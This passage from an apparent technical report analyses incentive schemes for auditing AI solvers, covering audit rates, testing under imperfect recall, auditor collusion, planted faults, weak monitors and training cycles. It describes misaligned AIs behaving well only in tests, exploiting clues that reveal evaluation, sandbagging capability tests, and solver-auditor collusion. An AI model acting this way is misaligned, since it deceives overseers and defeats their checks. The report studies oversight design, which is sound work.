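Suppose a solver earns 1.0 for claiming a finished program, 0.5 for claiming a partial one and 0.1 for abstaining, and loses 2 points for any false claim an audit exposes. To make abstaining at least as good as either lie, the principal must audit 45% of claims to have finished and 20% of claims to partial success, but need not audit abstentions. Claims to have finished need more audits because lying about finishing earns more.

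#### A case with two types

In the paper's small worked example, half the population is of the low type and half is of the high type. Low reports earn 1 and high reports earn 2, a false high report costs 4 if an audit exposes it, and each audit costs the principal 1. Before the payment, an honest low report is worth 3 to the principal, an honest high report 4 and a false high report nothing.

Only high reports need auditing. If the principal audits a share p of them, lying earns a low type 2 − 4p and honesty earns it 1, so the two are equal at p = 1/4. The principal's utility per person is

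- p when all the low types lie (p below 1/4), and
- (4 − p)/2 when everyone is honest (p above 1/4).

As p crosses 1/4, the principal's utility jumps from 0.25 to almost 1.875. At exactly 1/4, the low types are indifferent between lying and honesty, so any mixture of the two is an equilibrium. Das and colleagues assume that the agents settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the principal, which here is the one where all the low types lie. The principal therefore has no best audit rate. It can get as close to 1.875 as it likes by auditing slightly more than a quarter of high reports, but it can't reach 1.875.

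The principal in this model keeps the penalties it collects, whereas a developer collects nothing when it lowers a model's reward. Das and colleagues also consider social welfare, which is closer to a developer's position. Payments and penalties cancel out, leaving only the value of the reports and the cost of the audits. In the two-type case, welfare rises from 1.75 to almost 3.375 at the same threshold, so the advice is the same. With more types, the best rule for the principal can differ from the best rule for welfare. In the paper's simulations, the principal's best policy is generally stricter, because lies hurt the principal more than they hurt welfare.

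#### The general results

With many types, the principal has infinitely many audit vectors to choose from. The main theorem reduces the search to a short list of candidates. For each pair of a lowest honest type and a report that liars choose, the algorithm tries audit probabilities just inside the two ends of the range that produces that pair. It keeps the best vector it finds. The result comes within any chosen margin of the best achievable utility, and the computing time grows with the square of the number of types.

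The best audit policy can allow some lying. In one simulation with three types, when most people are of the highest type, the principal does best by letting everyone claim to be of that type, because catching the few liars would require auditing many honest people. A developer whose solver rarely fails could be in a similar position if each check is expensive and an undetected failure does little harm.

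Das and colleagues also prove that a higher penalty or a cheaper audit never makes the principal worse off, provided the principal chooses the audit rule well. When the penalty doubles, the principal can halve the audit probability. Liars then face the same expected penalty, so the population behaves as before with half as many audits.

They then ask whether the principal gains from an *adaptive* policy, which changes the audit rates after seeing the overall distribution of reports. Such a policy could threaten to audit everyone if too many people claim the highest type. When each audit has a cost and penalties do not rise proportionally faster than payments, an adaptive policy does no better than a fixed vector of audit rates, because people respond to the rates they end up facing, and the principal could have fixed those rates from the start. Under the same condition, the principal loses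 almost nothing from the worst-equilibrium assumption, because a slight increase in audits removes the bad equilibrium.

Both results assume the principal knows how common each type is. If the principal doesn't know this and the mix changes from round to round, a learning algorithm can try the vectors on the short list and favour those that have worked well. Its total shortfall against the best fixed vector grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

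#### A fixed number of audits

A developer with a team of reviewers may have a fixed number of audits instead of a cost for each one. This is worse for the principal because misbehaviour spreads the audits over more reports. In the two-type example, half the population makes a high report when everyone is honest, so auditing a quarter of those reports takes enough audits to cover an eighth of the population. If everyone makes a high report, the same number of audits covers only an eighth of the reports, and agents gain by lying.

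With a budget between an eighth and a quarter of the population, honesty can therefore be an equilibrium, but so can universal lying. Das and colleagues prove that below a certain budget (a quarter of the population in this example), universal lying is an equilibrium under every policy the principal can carry out. To rule it out, the principal needs twice the capacity it would use if everyone were honest. A review team sized for a well-behaved solver could be overwhelmed in the same way if the solver's behaviour got worse early in training.

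All of these theorems assume error-free audits and a population so large that no single person affects the distribution of reports. The paper leaves noisy audits and small groups as open problems.

### Exclusion instead of fines

Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025), in *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors*, consider a planner who cannot fine agents and repeatedly gives a single resource, such as computing time within a non-profit organisation, to one of several agents. In each round, every agent learns how much the resource would be worth to it, on a scale from 0 to 1, and reports a value. The planner gives the resource to the agent that reports the highest value and can then pay for an audit that reveals the true value. It can't take the resource back or charge for it, and it initially knows nothing about how the agents' values are distributed. It punishes an agent for lying by excluding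 it from all later rounds.

In the simplest version, the planner audits each winner with a fixed probability p. An exaggerated report can gain an agent at most 1 point in the current round, but it risks everything the agent expects to gain later. Honesty is therefore the better choice whenever p times that future gain is at least 1. At an audit rate of 5%, an agent must expect at least 20 points from future rounds for the audits to be certain to deter exaggeration.

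With two agents, 1,000 rounds and a 10% audit rate, the planner expects to run 100 audits, and the theorem limits the total value lost through misallocation to 20. Halving the number of audits doubles that limit.

Auditing at a fixed rate leads to too many audits early on, when agents have a lot to lose, and too few near the end. The main mechanism, AdaAudit, therefore sets the audit probability in inverse proportion to the number of rounds left, so it rises until it reaches 1. The expected number of audits grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, and the loss from misallocation never exceeds the square of the number of agents, however long the game lasts.

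To set these probabilities, the planner must also estimate how often each agent would win if everyone were honest. Agents could distort the estimate through their reports, so the planner asks all of them to flag an estimate that looks biased, and Dai and colleagues prove that honest flagging is in their interest. The guarantee is weaker than for the fixed rate because it requires at least one agent whose value for the resource always exceeds a known minimum, and it ensures only that a good equilibrium exists, while the fixed-rate result covers every equilibrium.

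Exclusion deters only agents that have something to gain in later rounds, and the solver in the coding experiment had nothing to gain from them. It would suit an agent whose reward adds up over a long series of tasks, but the developer would have to audit more heavily towards the end.

### Tests instead of penalties

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, go further and remove punishment altogether. Their principal is deciding whether to deploy an AI that may be misaligned, meaning that it prefers an action the principal considers bad. The principal also cannot restrict the AI's actions. It can only test the AI on simulated tasks before deciding, and base its decision on the results.

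If the AI can tell tests from real tasks, the tests are useless, because a misaligned AI will behave well until deployment. The principal in this model therefore makes the tests look identical to the real task and resets the AI's memory between them. The AI knows the procedure but not whether the current task is real, which game theorists call *imperfect recall*. A misaligned AI must then behave well with the same probability, γ, in every test and in deployment.

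An aligned AI and the principal both gain G from a good action in deployment and lose 1 from a bad one. A misaligned AI gains R from a bad action and loses 1 from a good one. Everyone gets 0 if the principal does not deploy. Suppose the principal runs N tests and deploys only after N good results. The misaligned AI then expects

γ^N × [(1 − γ) × R − γ].

If γ is 0, the AI never reaches deployment. If γ is 1, the AI is sure to reach deployment but takes the action it dislikes. The best value in between is

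γ = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1).

With R = 1 and a single test, the misaligned AI behaves well, and so passes, 25% of the time. With ten tests, it behaves well about 45% of the time, but its chance of passing all ten is 0.04%. The *screening effect* is that more tests make the AI more likely to behave well in each one, yet its chance of failing at least one still rises towards 100%.

The *disciplining effect* is that a misaligned AI also behaves well some of the time after deployment, because it uses the same γ in tests and on the real task. If R is greater than 1/G, the principal can do better by using this effect than by rejecting every misaligned AI. To use it, the principal runs many tests and deploys the AI if the share of good results exceeds a cut-off just below R/(R + 1). With R = 9 and G = 1, the misaligned AI behaves well about 90% of the time and is almost always deployed. If half of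 all AIs are misaligned, the principal's expected payoff is about 0.9, compared with 0.5 from perfect screening.

Disciplining an AI, unlike screening it, requires the principal to commit in advance. If deploying an AI known to be misaligned were strictly profitable, a principal that could change its mind would deploy it whatever the tests showed, so the AI would have no reason to behave well. Without commitment, the principal can therefore get no more than the payoff from perfect screening.

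Chen and colleagues also consider an AI that remembers earlier tasks but doesn't know how many tests there will be. If the principal commits to a testing rule in advance, a random number of tests can work as well as resetting the AI's memory. Without that commitment, the principal does no better than if it had decided whether to deploy before running any tests. In the last round that the principal might reach, a misaligned AI knows that the task is real and misbehaves. The principal learns nothing from good results before then, because a misaligned AI would have produced them too.

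#### When the AI has clues

Screening still works when the AI has partial clues about whether it is being tested, as long as every clue it can observe has some minimum chance of appearing in a test. Suppose a particular file is usually present in real tasks but in only 1% of tests, and a misaligned AI misbehaves whenever it sees the file. After 300 tests, there is about a 95% chance that the file has appeared at least once and exposed the AI. Screening therefore takes many more tests when the AI has a good clue.

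In the model, an aligned AI never makes a mistake, which leaves out a problem that arises with large numbers of tests. If an aligned AI fails 1% of tests through ordinary error, it too has about a 95% chance of failing at least one of 300. A principal that insists on a perfect record would reject almost all such systems, so it would need a way to tell mistakes from deliberate misbehaviour.

If a clue appears only in real tasks, an AI can pass any number of tests by behaving well when the clue is absent, then misbehave when it appears. The guarantee therefore depends on how closely the tests resemble deployment. Developers' own reports give some evidence of how often current models recognise an evaluation. A random audit of real work avoids this problem if the principal draws the sample after the solver has finished, because the work then contains no clue about whether an audit will follow.

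## Theory: giving the auditor reason to audit honestly

A fixed audit rate has little value if the auditor does not report honestly. An auditor may stay silent because reading takes effort and a flag can turn out to be wrong. If the reward for catches is large and the penalty for false alarms is small, it may flag nearly everything. It may also collude with the solver and let bad work through because both earn more reward that way.

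The running example gives the solver and auditor a motive to collude, because their combined reward is highest when bad work goes uncaught. That reward is 1.5, all of it the solver's, compared with 1 for unchallenged good work and 0.4 for bad work that the auditor catches.

Whether trained models would act on this motive depends on the training. Models cannot pay each other, and when training updates each one only on its own reward, it does not directly push the auditor to leave a problem unreported for the solver's benefit. The risk is greater if the two models share parameters, are trained on a common total score, or already have their own aims. Agarwal and colleagues give collusion and *sandbagging* (deliberate underperformance) as reasons to set both models' rewards together.

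### Making honesty pay

In 1974, Becker and George Stigler extended the economics of crime to the police in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*. They proposed paying enforcers so well that a bribe is not worth the risk of losing the job. If a bribe is worth 2 and has a 5% chance of being discovered, the job must be worth at least 40 more than the enforcer's next-best option.

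Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) includes the bribe in its model. A supervisor finds evidence about an agent and can hide it but not forge it. To prevent collusion, the principal pays the supervisor at least as much for the evidence as the agent would pay to suppress it. In the running example, the auditor's silence saves a guilty solver 2 points, while a catch earns the auditor only 0.9 after the 0.1 deducted for the audit. The reward for a catch would therefore have to rise from 1 to 2.1.

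Under Tirole's rule, the auditor's catch reward must rise with the agent's penalty gap, because a larger gap makes the auditor's silence worth more to the agent. The simple game set the two separately. With a gap of 10, the catch reward must be at least 10.1. A reward that large guards against collusion, but when verdicts can be wrong, it also makes the auditor challenge everything unless the penalty for false positives rises too.

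In *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (1993), Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée added an external auditor who costs more than the internal one but does not collude. The principal can call in the external auditor at random, which limits what the insiders gain by hiding information.

Other economists saw the auditor as a way around the commitment problem. Nahum Melumad and Dilip Mookherjee argued in *Delegation as Commitment* (1989) that a government that cannot promise to keep auditing honest taxpayers can hand the job to an agency whose pay makes it willing to continue. Roland Strausz made a related case for hiring a supervisor in *Delegation of Monitoring in a Principal-Agent Relationship* (1997). In the running example, if r_fp and r_audit are set to zero, the auditor loses nothing by auditing good work, so it is willing to audit 26% of submissions even when it never finds a fault. However,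 these rewards give it no reason to read those submissions carefully.

### Planted violations

If the solver always behaves well, a lazy auditor and a careful one file the same reports. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) proposes a contract that holds the monitor accountable for its monitoring, even when monitoring takes effort and nobody else sees what the monitor saw. The principal occasionally asks the worker, in secret, to break the rules, and pays the monitor for reporting the violation. The monitor doesn't know when this will happen, so it has to keep looking to earn the payment.

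Suppose that reading a piece of work properly costs the auditor 0.1 and reveals any fault, and that the principal plants faults in a share s of otherwise good work. Leaving aside the separate charge per audit, reading pays better than passing everything unread when

s × r_catch > 0.1.

The principal must plant faults in more than 10% of the work if the catch reward is 1, or more than 1% if it is 10. The auditor could also earn every catch reward by flagging all the work without reading it, but the false-positive penalty prevents this as long as (1 − s) × r_fp is more than 0.1.

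The share of planted faults can shrink towards zero as the reward grows, but it cannot reach zero. Under this arrangement, which Rahman calls *virtual enforcement*, the principal gets the behaviour it wants almost all the time, and the remaining violations keep the monitor attentive.

For software, the method looks practical. A developer can insert a known bug into a working program after the solver has finished, so the solver has no information about the bug to pass to the auditor, and the developer knows the right verdict without a separate check. The weakness is that planted bugs may not be realistic, and an auditor that can tell them from natural ones will learn to find only the planted ones.

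### Random review of unflagged work

Agarwal and colleagues propose a protocol that uses the solver's real mistakes instead of planted ones. The auditor does cheap screening, and a *judge* (a human, a debate or another evaluator outside the two models' control) does the expensive review. The authors did not use it in their own coding experiment. Each prompt goes through three steps:

1. The solver abstains or submits an answer. Abstentions get their own score and do not go to the judge.
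2. The auditor reads the answer and either flags it as wrong or leaves it unflagged.
3. The judge reviews every flagged answer and a random share ρ of the unflagged ones.

The system draws the random sample after the answer and the flag are final, and neither model sees the draw. A judged answer falls into one of four cases.

| | Judge finds it bad | Judge finds it good |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Successful catch | Unsuccessful flag |
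| Unflagged | Miss exposed by review | Confirmed pass |

In the simple game, the auditor lost nothing by staying silent. The important addition here is that the principal can penalise both models when review exposes a miss, so the auditor now risks a penalty by staying silent. An unflagged answer that the judge never saw has no verdict, and Agarwal and colleagues warn against recording it as correct.

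The effect of the penalty for a miss, r_miss, depends on the review rate ρ. Let v be the auditor's estimate of the chance that the judge would find the answer bad. A flag earns v × r_catch − (1 − v) × r_fp − r_audit on average, while silence loses ρ × v × r_miss. With the running example's rewards and no penalty for misses, flagging gives the auditor a higher expected reward when v is above 55%. At a 5% review rate, a miss penalty of 1 lowers that threshold only to 54%, while a penalty of 20 lowers it to 37%. To keep the threshold the same as ρ falls, the penalty has to grow in proportion to 1/ρ.

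Random review may also protect the auditor from retaliation by the solver. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) studies a game between a principal, an agent and a monitor whose reports nobody can verify. If the principal acts only on the monitor's reports, a punished agent knows that the monitor reported it and can retaliate. Under random review, a penalty does not reveal whether the auditor flagged the solver. This would matter mainly for systems in which the two models also rate each other or work together later.

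#### Estimating how much work is bad

The judged answers are a skewed sample because the judge sees every flagged answer but few of the others. Suppose a solver submits 1,000 answers and the auditor flags 100, of which the judge finds 60 bad. The judge also reviews 5% of the 900 unflagged answers, or 45, and finds 9 of them bad. Of the 145 judged answers, 48% are bad, which is twice the estimated 24% among all 1,000.

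The correction, *inverse-probability weighting*, counts each judged answer as many times as needed to stand in for the similar answers that the judge did not see:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ (S_i / π_i) × g_i.

Here n is the number of answers submitted, S_i is 1 if the judge reviewed answer i and 0 otherwise, and g_i is the quantity to average, such as the principal's value for the outcome. The chance of review, π_i, is 1 for flagged answers and ρ for unflagged ones. In the example, each reviewed unflagged answer counts 20 times, so the estimate is 60 + 9 × 20 = 240 bad answers, or 24%.

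The estimate is right on average but noisy when ρ is small. If 180 of the 900 unflagged answers are bad, the estimated share has a standard error of about 6 percentage points at a 5% review rate, under 3 points at 20%, and 13 points at 1%. A principal that uses such estimates to compare reward profiles could easily mistake noise for improvement.

Weighting also doesn't correct the judge's own mistakes. If the judge marks 90% of bad answers and 10% of good answers as bad, a measured rate of 24% bad answers corresponds to a true rate of about 17.5%.

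#### When review deters the solver

Agarwal and colleagues work out the solver's side of the protocol and leave the full equilibrium for later analysis. Let q_M be the chance that truly bad work reaches the judge and q_A the chance that truly good work does. The judge condemns bad work at the rate κ_tp and good work at the rate κ_fp, and ε is the chance that the solver does the opposite of what it chose. Then

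solver's margin = (1 − 2ε) × (r_A − r_M) × (q_M × κ_tp − q_A × κ_fp) − Ω.

q_M × κ_tp is the chance that bad work ends in a guilty verdict, and q_A × κ_fp is the chance that good work does. A penalty can deter the solver only if the first chance is larger than the second.

The table assumes a 5% review rate, a temptation of 0.5 and the same error rates as earlier (ε of 5%, κ_tp of 0.9 and κ_fp of 0.1).

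| Auditor's behaviour | q_M | q_A | Penalty gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags | 5% | 5% | about 14 |
| Flags 60% of bad work and 10% of good | 62% | 14.5% | about 1 |
| Flags half the good work and no bad work | 5% | 52.5% | no gap is enough |

With a silent auditor, the gap needed to deter the solver is 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.05 × 0.8), or 13.9. Random review alone can therefore deter the solver, but only with a gap seven times the running example's. Under GRPO, even 14 may be too low, because there is a 66% chance that the judge reviews none of the answers in a group of eight bad ones. With a moderately good auditor, a gap of about 1 is enough.

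In the last row, a larger penalty makes matters worse because good work is more likely than bad work to end in a guilty verdict. With these error rates, this happens only if good work reaches the judge more than nine times as often as bad work, which would take a badly broken or hostile auditor. A smaller but more likely problem is that the judge may be less accurate on the hard cases the auditor sends it than on ordinary work, and the error rates can drift as both models change.

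### Paying the auditor by default

Work on regulation also makes the case for penalising auditors for exposed misses instead of relying on rewards for catches. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) models how a government might pay private auditors of AI companies when it cannot tell careful auditors from careless ones. In the model, careful auditing costs 1 unit more and detects unsafe development 60% of the time, while careless auditing detects nothing. Companies know which kind of auditor they have before they decide how safely to work.

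Bova compares two ways for a government to pay auditors. It can offer a bounty for each unsafe company an auditor catches, or it can pay every auditor by default and take the money back when it learns the auditor missed a violation. If the payment is 1.2 and companies behave safely only under a careful auditor, the auditor's net income is as follows.

| Payment scheme | Careful auditor | Careless auditor |
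|---|---|---|
| Bounty for each catch | −1 | 0 |
| Paid by default, withdrawn for an exposed miss | 0.2 | 0 |

Careful auditors deter violations, so they have nothing to catch and earn no bounties, however large the bounty is. Under default payment, careful auditing is worthwhile for the auditor once the payment covers the extra cost of being careful.

Bova also simulates 50 auditors and 50 companies that tend to copy their more successful peers. With bounties, auditors stop investing in careful work and companies behave as if there were no auditors. Default payment makes careful auditing common but not universal. Once companies have become safe out of habit, auditors can become careless again, and unsafe development can then return. Combining default payment with bounties weakens its benefit.

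The model assumes that the government learns of every violation that a careless auditor misses. If it learned of only 5% of them, as with a 5% random review, the careless auditor would keep its payment in the other 95% of cases. The payment would then have to exceed 20 for careful auditing to be worthwhile. Bova acknowledges that the scheme depends on the government's own monitoring.

Default payment also fails against companies that are unsafe whatever the auditor does. A careful auditor would then keep the payment of 1.2 only 36% of the time, which does not cover its cost, so it stops auditing carefully. Bova regards this as a useful safeguard against overregulation where audits cannot change behaviour. A developer would probably disagree, since it most needs to catch a solver that misbehaves regardless of audits.

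### More than one auditor

Agarwal and colleagues suggest extending their setup to several auditors and calling in the judge when at least k of them flag the work. Suppose three auditors each flag 60% of bad work and 10% of good work, and their mistakes are independent. If one flag is enough, the judge sees 94% of the bad work and 27% of the good. If two are required, the judge sees 65% of the bad work and 3% of the good. Most of the advantage of using several auditors disappears if they are copies of one model and make the same mistakes.

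More auditors can also mean less effort from each. Suppose that a fifth of the work is bad, an auditor who reads bad work catches it with probability 0.6, reading costs 0.1, one flag is enough to call the judge, and every auditor receives 1 whenever any of them makes a catch. A lone auditor reads, because reading earns it 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 on average. A second auditor adds a catch only when the first misses, so its reading is worth 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.048, which is less than the cost. It does better to skip reading and share the reward. Because of this *free-riding*, adding auditors on a shared reward might add no scrutiny.

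False alarms can also spread when auditors see one another's flags. With the same figures, two independent flags make a piece of work 90% likely to be bad. A third auditor that reads the work and finds nothing would still put the chance of a fault at 80%. That is above the 55% at which flagging has the higher expected reward, so it flags the work anyway. The third flag therefore adds no information. The principal could avoid this by hiding the flags until every auditor has decided.

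Agarwal and colleagues recommend crediting "informative" complaints that contribute to a correct verdict and penalising needless ones, but they admit that deciding which complaints are informative may be hard.

### Agents with hidden aims and abilities

The schemes so far assume that the principal knows, or can at least bound, the solver's temptation. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) drops that assumption. In its framework, an agent's *type* covers what it wants, what it can do and what it can find out, and the principal knows none of these. The agent reports a type, receives a recommended plan and a schedule of rewards, and then acts. A "report" can be anything the principal observes before deciding how to treat the agent, including its score on a capability test.

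The mechanism has to make it worthwhile for the agent to report its type truthfully (*honesty*) and to follow the plan it is given (*obedience*). Rewarding each separately is not enough, because an agent might lie about its type to get a plan that it then ignores. It helps the principal that an agent can deliberately fail a test it could pass but cannot pass one beyond its ability.

Their model shows how this asymmetry can lead to sandbagging. The right action is a number between 0 and 1, and a biased agent wants to exceed it by b. The principal caps the agent's actions, ideally at the agent's capability or 1 − b, whichever is lower. A weak agent with capability 0.6 and bias 0.1 should get a cap of 0.6, while a stronger one with capability 0.9 and bias 0.5 should get 0.5. The stronger agent would then fail the test on purpose to get the cap of 0.6.

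If bias rises with capability throughout the population, testing agents' capability is no better for the principal than setting a single cap for everyone. If bias falls with capability, testing works as well as knowing each agent's type. The value of a capability test thus depends on how bias varies with capability, which the test does not measure.

#### Scoring agents on reports about each other

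A principal with no trusted judge can sometimes compare agents' reports with one another. In an example from Bergemann and colleagues, the true state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each of two agents sees a private signal. Both see "high" in state 1, but in state 0 one of them, chosen at random, sees "low". The principal wants both agents to choose the action that matches the state, but each agent always prefers action 1.

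An agent that sees "low" knows that the other agent saw "high". An agent that sees "high" thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other agent also saw "high". The principal uses these beliefs to construct a score that depends on both reports.

| | Other reports high | Other reports low |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reports high | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Agent reports low | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent that saw "high" expects to receive 5/9 for reporting "high" and 1/3 for lying, while an agent that saw "low" expects 1 for reporting "low" and 7/9 for lying. A further payment cancels each agent's preference for action 1, and the mechanism allows only the action that the reports call for. Both agents then report honestly, and the principal always gets the right action.

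Bergemann and colleagues prove more generally that, with at least two agents, such scores can produce any behaviour the agents are capable of if every type of agent holds different beliefs about the other agents and the principal knows those beliefs. They present this result as a benchmark. Its conditions are demanding, since few developers could say what a model believes about another model's private information.

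Honesty is also just one of this mechanism's equilibria. If one agent always reports "low" and the other always reports "high", neither gains by changing its report, as the table shows. The reports are then worthless, and the principal gets the right action only half the time. If the agents could collude by binding themselves to always report "high", each would score 7/9, compared with an average of 2/3 for honesty. Bergemann and colleagues require only that the desired outcome be one of the equilibria, and they leave ruling out other equilibria and collusion to future work.

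### A weak monitor for a strong agent

Another of their examples is closer to scalable oversight. A strong agent sees the true state, a number between 0 and 1, and chooses an action. The principal wants the action to equal the state, but the agent wants it to exceed the state by b, the agent's bias. A weak monitor cannot see the state but can see b, perhaps by reading the agent's written reasoning. The monitor has its own bias, w. Each party's loss is the squared distance between the action taken and the action that party wants.

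The principal decides how much power to give the monitor. Under *approval*, the monitor either lets the agent act freely or imposes a fixed action of 1/2. Under *permissions*, it chooses which actions to allow. Under *reward design*, it chooses the agent's reward for every action. The table gives the principal's average loss when the monitor has a bias of 0.1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

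| Monitor's power | Strong agent unbiased | Strong agent's bias 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0 | 0.090 |
| Permissions | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Reward design | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A monitor that designs rewards can remove the agent's bias completely, but it replaces that bias with its own. Reward design therefore helps when the agent is badly biased but does harm when the agent is already well behaved. With these numbers, approval works best when the chance of a biased agent is below about 9%, permissions work best between about 9% and 12%, and reward design works best above about 12%.

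#### A menu that keeps the monitor honest

The principal can do better by limiting the monitor to a menu of reward schedules, one for each bias the agent might have. The schedule for a reported bias of 0.3 lowers the reward for higher actions just enough to cancel a bias of 0.3. If the report is true, the agent's action matches the state exactly. This is the *first best*, the outcome the principal would choose if it knew everything.

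A monitor with a bias of 0.1 would prefer to report 0.2, because this leaves the agent with a bias of 0.1, the same as the monitor's. To discourage this, each schedule also permits two extreme actions, one far above 1 and one far below 0, with rewards set so that the agent chooses them only if the monitor has lied. For example, if the upper action is 1.8, a false report of 0.2 leads the agent to choose it whenever the state is above 0.9. The monitor's average loss is then about 0.056, compared with 0.010 under honesty, so it does better to tell the truth.

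Bergemann and colleagues prove that such a menu achieves the first-best outcome for any monitor whose bias is within a known limit. The principal does not need to know the exact bias, and the monitor strictly prefers an honest report to any other the menu allows.

#### How far the result depends on its assumptions

The theoretically best menu requires the monitor to know the agent's bias exactly. If an honest monitor mistakes a bias of 0.3 for 0.2, the error triggers the same extreme actions as a lie would, and the principal's average loss is about 0.08. That is eight times its loss when a monitor with a bias of 0.1 designs the rewards, and nearly as large as its loss when the agent acts freely. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning will surely make such errors, so this menu may be a poor choice in practice.

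The principal must also commit to permitting actions that it knows to be bad. An occasional extreme action might do little harm in a sandboxed training run, but in a deployed system the principal would have strong reason to block it, and a monitor that expected this could lie safely.

The framework treats rewards as free and unlimited. This matters most when scoring agents on each other's reports, because the scores must be larger when the types' beliefs are more alike. If two types' beliefs differ by one percentage point and an agent can gain 1 unit by lying, the scores may need to be multiplied by 5,000. A developer can easily set rewards that large, but GRPO would cancel most of the increase when it normalizes them.

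Limits on rewards are even more damaging when auditors collude. In *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, Strulovici (2021) studies a chain of guardians who monitor one another and have no ethical motives. If any two neighbours can strike a corrupt deal, monitoring is impossible unless rewards or punishments are unbounded, so adding another layer of self-interested auditors does not solve the problem. The screening protocol avoids this result only by assuming a judge that the two models cannot influence.

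A reward can depend only on what the evaluator can measure. Bergemann and colleagues classify mechanisms by how precisely the evaluator observes the action and the state of the world. Incentives are useless if the evaluator observes neither, and the principal can reward exactly what it wants if the evaluator observes both. Their weak-monitor example assumes that the evaluator sees the action exactly but cannot see the state at all. Auditing a solver is often different, because the action itself may be hidden, such as whether the solver faked a test result. A menu that assigns a reward to each action cannot help until some check has established what the solver did.

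## Theory: what happens while both sides are still learning

The running example's equilibrium has 45% good work and 25% audits, but models in training start elsewhere and move in small steps. Agarwal and colleagues warn that these steps generally do not lead to the equilibrium, and the two margins show why.

### A cycle in four steps

With the rewards in the running example, the solver's margin is 2 × p_audit − 0.5 and the auditor's is 0.9 − 2 × p_align. Good work becomes more frequent when the solver's margin is positive, and auditing becomes more frequent when the auditor's margin is positive.

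| Good work | Audit rate | Solver's margin | Auditor's margin | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | −0.3 | +0.3 | Less good work, more audits |
| 30% | 50% | +0.5 | +0.3 | More good work, more audits |
| 70% | 50% | +0.5 | −0.5 | More good work, fewer audits |
| 70% | 10% | −0.3 | −0.5 | Less good work, fewer audits |

Each row leads to the next, and the last leads back to the first. Both sides overshoot. When good work climbs back to 45%, audits are still well above 25%, so the solver keeps improving. By the time audits fall to 25%, good work is so common that the auditor keeps cutting back.

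The size of the loop follows from the *replicator dynamics*, a standard model of learning in which good work grows at the rate p_align × (1 − p_align) × the solver's margin, and audits follow the corresponding equation. Starting from 45% good work and 50% audits, both cycle indefinitely, good work between about 22% and 70% and audits between about 8% and 50%.

Over a full loop, the rate of good work averages 45%, the audit rate averages 25%, and the principal's value averages −0.04, the same as at equilibrium. But a developer deploys the models from one moment in training. With the toy game's values, those models would be worth about 0.28 to the principal if training stopped when good work peaked, and −0.34 if it stopped when good work was at its lowest.

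### Why the cycle does not die out

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved that such cycles occur under a family of learning rules called *follow the regularized leader*. These rules favour the actions with the highest total payoff so far while keeping some randomness. They have *no regret*, meaning that in the long run a player's average payoff is at least as good as that of the best single action in hindsight.

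The proof covers two-player zero-sum games whose equilibrium gives every action some probability. It shows that from almost every starting point, the players' strategies return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often. The audit game is not zero-sum, but the theorem still applies because these learning rules respond only to differences in payoff between a player's own actions. In the running example, those differences exactly match those of a zero-sum game. With other rewards, they match those of a rescaled zero-sum game, which the theorem also covers.

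*No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2020) extended the negative result to every finite game. It showed that under these rules a mixed equilibrium cannot be both stable (paths that start nearby stay nearby) and attracting (paths that start nearby end there). Only a *strict* equilibrium, where each player has a single best action, can be both. The audit game has no strict equilibrium when the temptation is positive and the other usual conditions hold, so learning has no point where it would reliably settle.

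The argument uses a cluster of starting points, each described by the total payoff each action has earned. Learning moves and stretches the cluster but never changes its volume. A mixed equilibrium therefore can't be both stable and attracting, because learning would then have to shrink the cluster to a point.

Both papers treat learning as continuous, but real training takes separate steps. Flokas and colleagues cite work showing that, with separate steps, play in zero-sum games spirals away from the equilibrium. In the running example, if both sides update at the same time with a step size of 0.1, a small loop grows by about 15% each time round. If they take turns making small steps, the loop stays the same size.

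Randomness in the players' actions also keeps their strategies changing. *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No Regret Learning* (2020) shows that a learning rule with a better regret guarantee must react more strongly to chance fluctuations in the other player's actions. For a broad class of rules with the best possible guarantee, the mixed strategies cannot converge.

A developer can damp the cycle by penalising each model for moving away from its original behaviour, usually with a *KL penalty*, which measures how far the output probabilities have shifted. In the running example, the penalty makes the loop spiral inwards, but the point where it settles depends partly on how the original models behaved. Agarwal and colleagues set this penalty to zero in their coding experiment.

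### What a penalty's size means under GRPO

The margins assume that doubling a reward doubles its pull on the model. GRPO breaks that link by giving each answer i in a group the training signal

A_i = (R_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation),

where R_i is the answer's reward. A positive signal makes the answer more probable and a negative one makes it less probable.

If a group contains only two different rewards, their sizes cancel out, as in the earlier case of one penalized answer among eight.

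A third outcome changes this. The next table is this report's own calculation, not a result from Agarwal and colleagues. It is for a group of eight responses with four correct answers (+1), two abstentions (+0.1) and two caught errors.

| Reward for a caught error | Signal on correct answers | Signal on abstentions | Signal on caught errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +0.88 | −0.21 | −1.55 |
| −10 | +0.64 | +0.45 | −1.73 |
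| −100 | +0.58 | +0.56 | −1.73 |

With a penalty of −1, the group's mean reward is 0.275, so an abstention scores below average and training discourages it. With −10, the mean drops to −1.975 and training encourages it. The effect reverses at a penalty of −1.7. Some implementations calculate the standard deviation by dividing by seven instead of eight, which gives −0.20 and +0.42 for the first two rows.

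The heavier penalty barely changes the signal on errors. It mainly makes abstention look almost as good as a correct answer, and at −100 such groups give the solver hardly any reason to solve a problem rather than decline.

The auditor's rewards may lose even more of their meaning. In the coding experiment, all eight auditor responses in a group concerned the same program. If every challenge to a bad program exposes the bug, a group contains only catches and silences when the program is bad, and only false positives and silences when it is good. The sizes of the rewards cancel in both cases because the group has only two different rewards.

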